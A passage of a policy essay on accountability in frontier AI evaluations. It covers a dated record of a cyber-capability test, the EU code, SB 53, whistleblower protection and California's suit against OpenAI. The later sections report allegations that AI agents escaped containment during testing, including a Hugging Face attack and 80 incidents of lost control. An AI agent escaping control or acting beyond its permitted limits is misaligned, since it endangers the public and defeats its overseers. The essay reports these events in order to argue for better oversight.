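| 2 March | Assumption | Anyone who can break into such networks can solve at least ten tasks. Four professional testers each solved 24 or more. We have no evidence for a model that works in ways people would not. |
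| 2 March | Interests | Two of the five people who built the tasks own shares in the company. |
| 3 March | Objection | Security specialist: five attempts are too few, because attackers can retry cheaply. I would use 20. |
| 4 March | Reply | Risk officer: 20 attempts at everything would take too much computing power. If the model solves seven, eight or nine tasks, we will run 20 attempts at each task and keep the threshold at ten. |
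| 12 March | Change | One task had a broken tool. We repaired it and reran the task. The model failed both versions. |
| 18 March | Result | Eight tasks solved with five attempts, 13 with 20. The model is above the threshold. |
| 18 March | Expiry | Repeat after further training or a new scaffold, and by 18 June in any case. |
| 2 April | Review | The board's risk committee read the record and asked why no outsider had checked the tasks. |

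The security specialist's objection changed the verdict. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 23% chance of solving it within five attempts and a 64% chance within 20. The risk officer had agreed in advance what to do about a result just below ten solved tasks, so nobody had to argue about extra attempts after seeing that the model had solved eight.

The dates let an auditor confirm that the reply came before the result, but only if staff can't alter them. The company should therefore keep the record in a system that the evaluation team can add to but not edit.

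Keeping such a record for every small test would waste time and encourage people to copy old entries. A developer could require the full record only for evaluations that help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and a single line for the rest.

### What the law requires

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both let developers choose their own tests, but the European code covers the people who run those tests in more detail.

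The EU published the code in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, and checking that the management works. Its evaluators need suitable expertise and enough time, computing power and access to the model. It must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

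Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies for guidance on reporting. Only two entries called for information about evaluators' access and resources, and one of them was the AI Act, which they scored together with a late draft of its code. Only eight of the 21 called for information about how companies select and pay evaluators.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether models have reached dangerous levels of ability and how they govern this work. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

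This makes a developer answerable for its published promises, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. A developer that named the person who approves each test could break the law by letting someone else approve one. It would have more freedom over who approves tests if it referred only to an "appropriate governance function", as Google DeepMind does. A law could remove that advantage by requiring every framework to identify the role that approves evaluation methods. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies largely on safety protocols that developers write themselves.

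In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The auditor provision goes further than SB 53, which requires developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators but not to hire any. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor found that no one had approved a company's tests, the company could do nothing. Some US legislators have proposed a law that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports.

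### Protecting people who object

Staff will not record objections if they expect to lose their jobs for it. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators (Sherry, *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*). Under broad confidentiality agreements, people who spoke out could lose shares they had already earned.

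Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

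Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards. All three regarded the company's reasons as pretexts.

OpenAI denies this. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company describes a "breach of trust" but gives no specific reasons for the dismissals.

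The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons it cannot publish, but notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Whoever is right, an employee who knows only that two colleagues linked their dismissals to outside evaluators may decide not to return an evaluator's call.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful whatever happened in their case. A company could list what staff may share with each assessor and log any special permission. If it later accused an employee of leaking, either side could cite those records as evidence. The researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated Press. With a clear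 list, he would not have had to decide for himself which details were sensitive.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

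SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report, so talking to METR alone would not bring an employee under this part of the law. Earlier warnings to managers might. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, and that he believed OpenAI fired him for these warnings. A court would have to decide whether the warnings met the legal test and whether they contributed to his dismissal.

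Most disagreements about methods would not meet that standard. A statistician who thinks a team should discard runs in which the model cheated, for example, would struggle to show a specific and substantial danger to the public. Developers therefore need their own rule that protects anyone who records an objection to a method, however minor the objection. If the company later wants to dismiss that person, someone outside their chain of command could review the case and put the reasons in writing. An employee who does poor work might file objections to gain protection, but the reviewer could still approve the dismissal.

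### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. No court had ruled on the claims when International Business Times UK reported them in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

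Several of the allegations concern decisions about testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also reports an allegation that the company kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security measures could not reliably contain them. To prove this, the state would need to show what OpenAI's staff knew and when, and a dated record of objections would contain that kind of information.

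Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If a court accepted that argument, voluntary safety statements, perhaps including those made under the White House accord, could carry legal risk.

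Bonta's statement refers to 80 known incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, and International Business Times UK points out that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists OpenAI's responses to the attack, including technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. OpenAI says it will keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

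The state wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. Even so, the testing order and the loss of profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties.

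Even if the state wins outright, the suit might not make any individual answer for a decision. It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, with room to add up to 100 other defendants. The Florida Attorney General's Office, by contrast, seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, though its complaint concerns harm from OpenAI's products, not its test methods. Personal liability would give an executive a strong reason to ask who had checked a test. It could also make specialists reluctant to take responsibility for a method if they feared being held liable too.

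Litigation can also discourage record-keeping. A note showing that a manager overruled a specialist could become the state's best evidence, so lawyers may advise staff to write less. Bonta already accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA. A developer with good records would have more to hand over than one with none, and might look worse for it. Legislators could correct this by requiring developers to record how they chose their evaluation methods, and by letting courts treat a missing record as evidence against the company.
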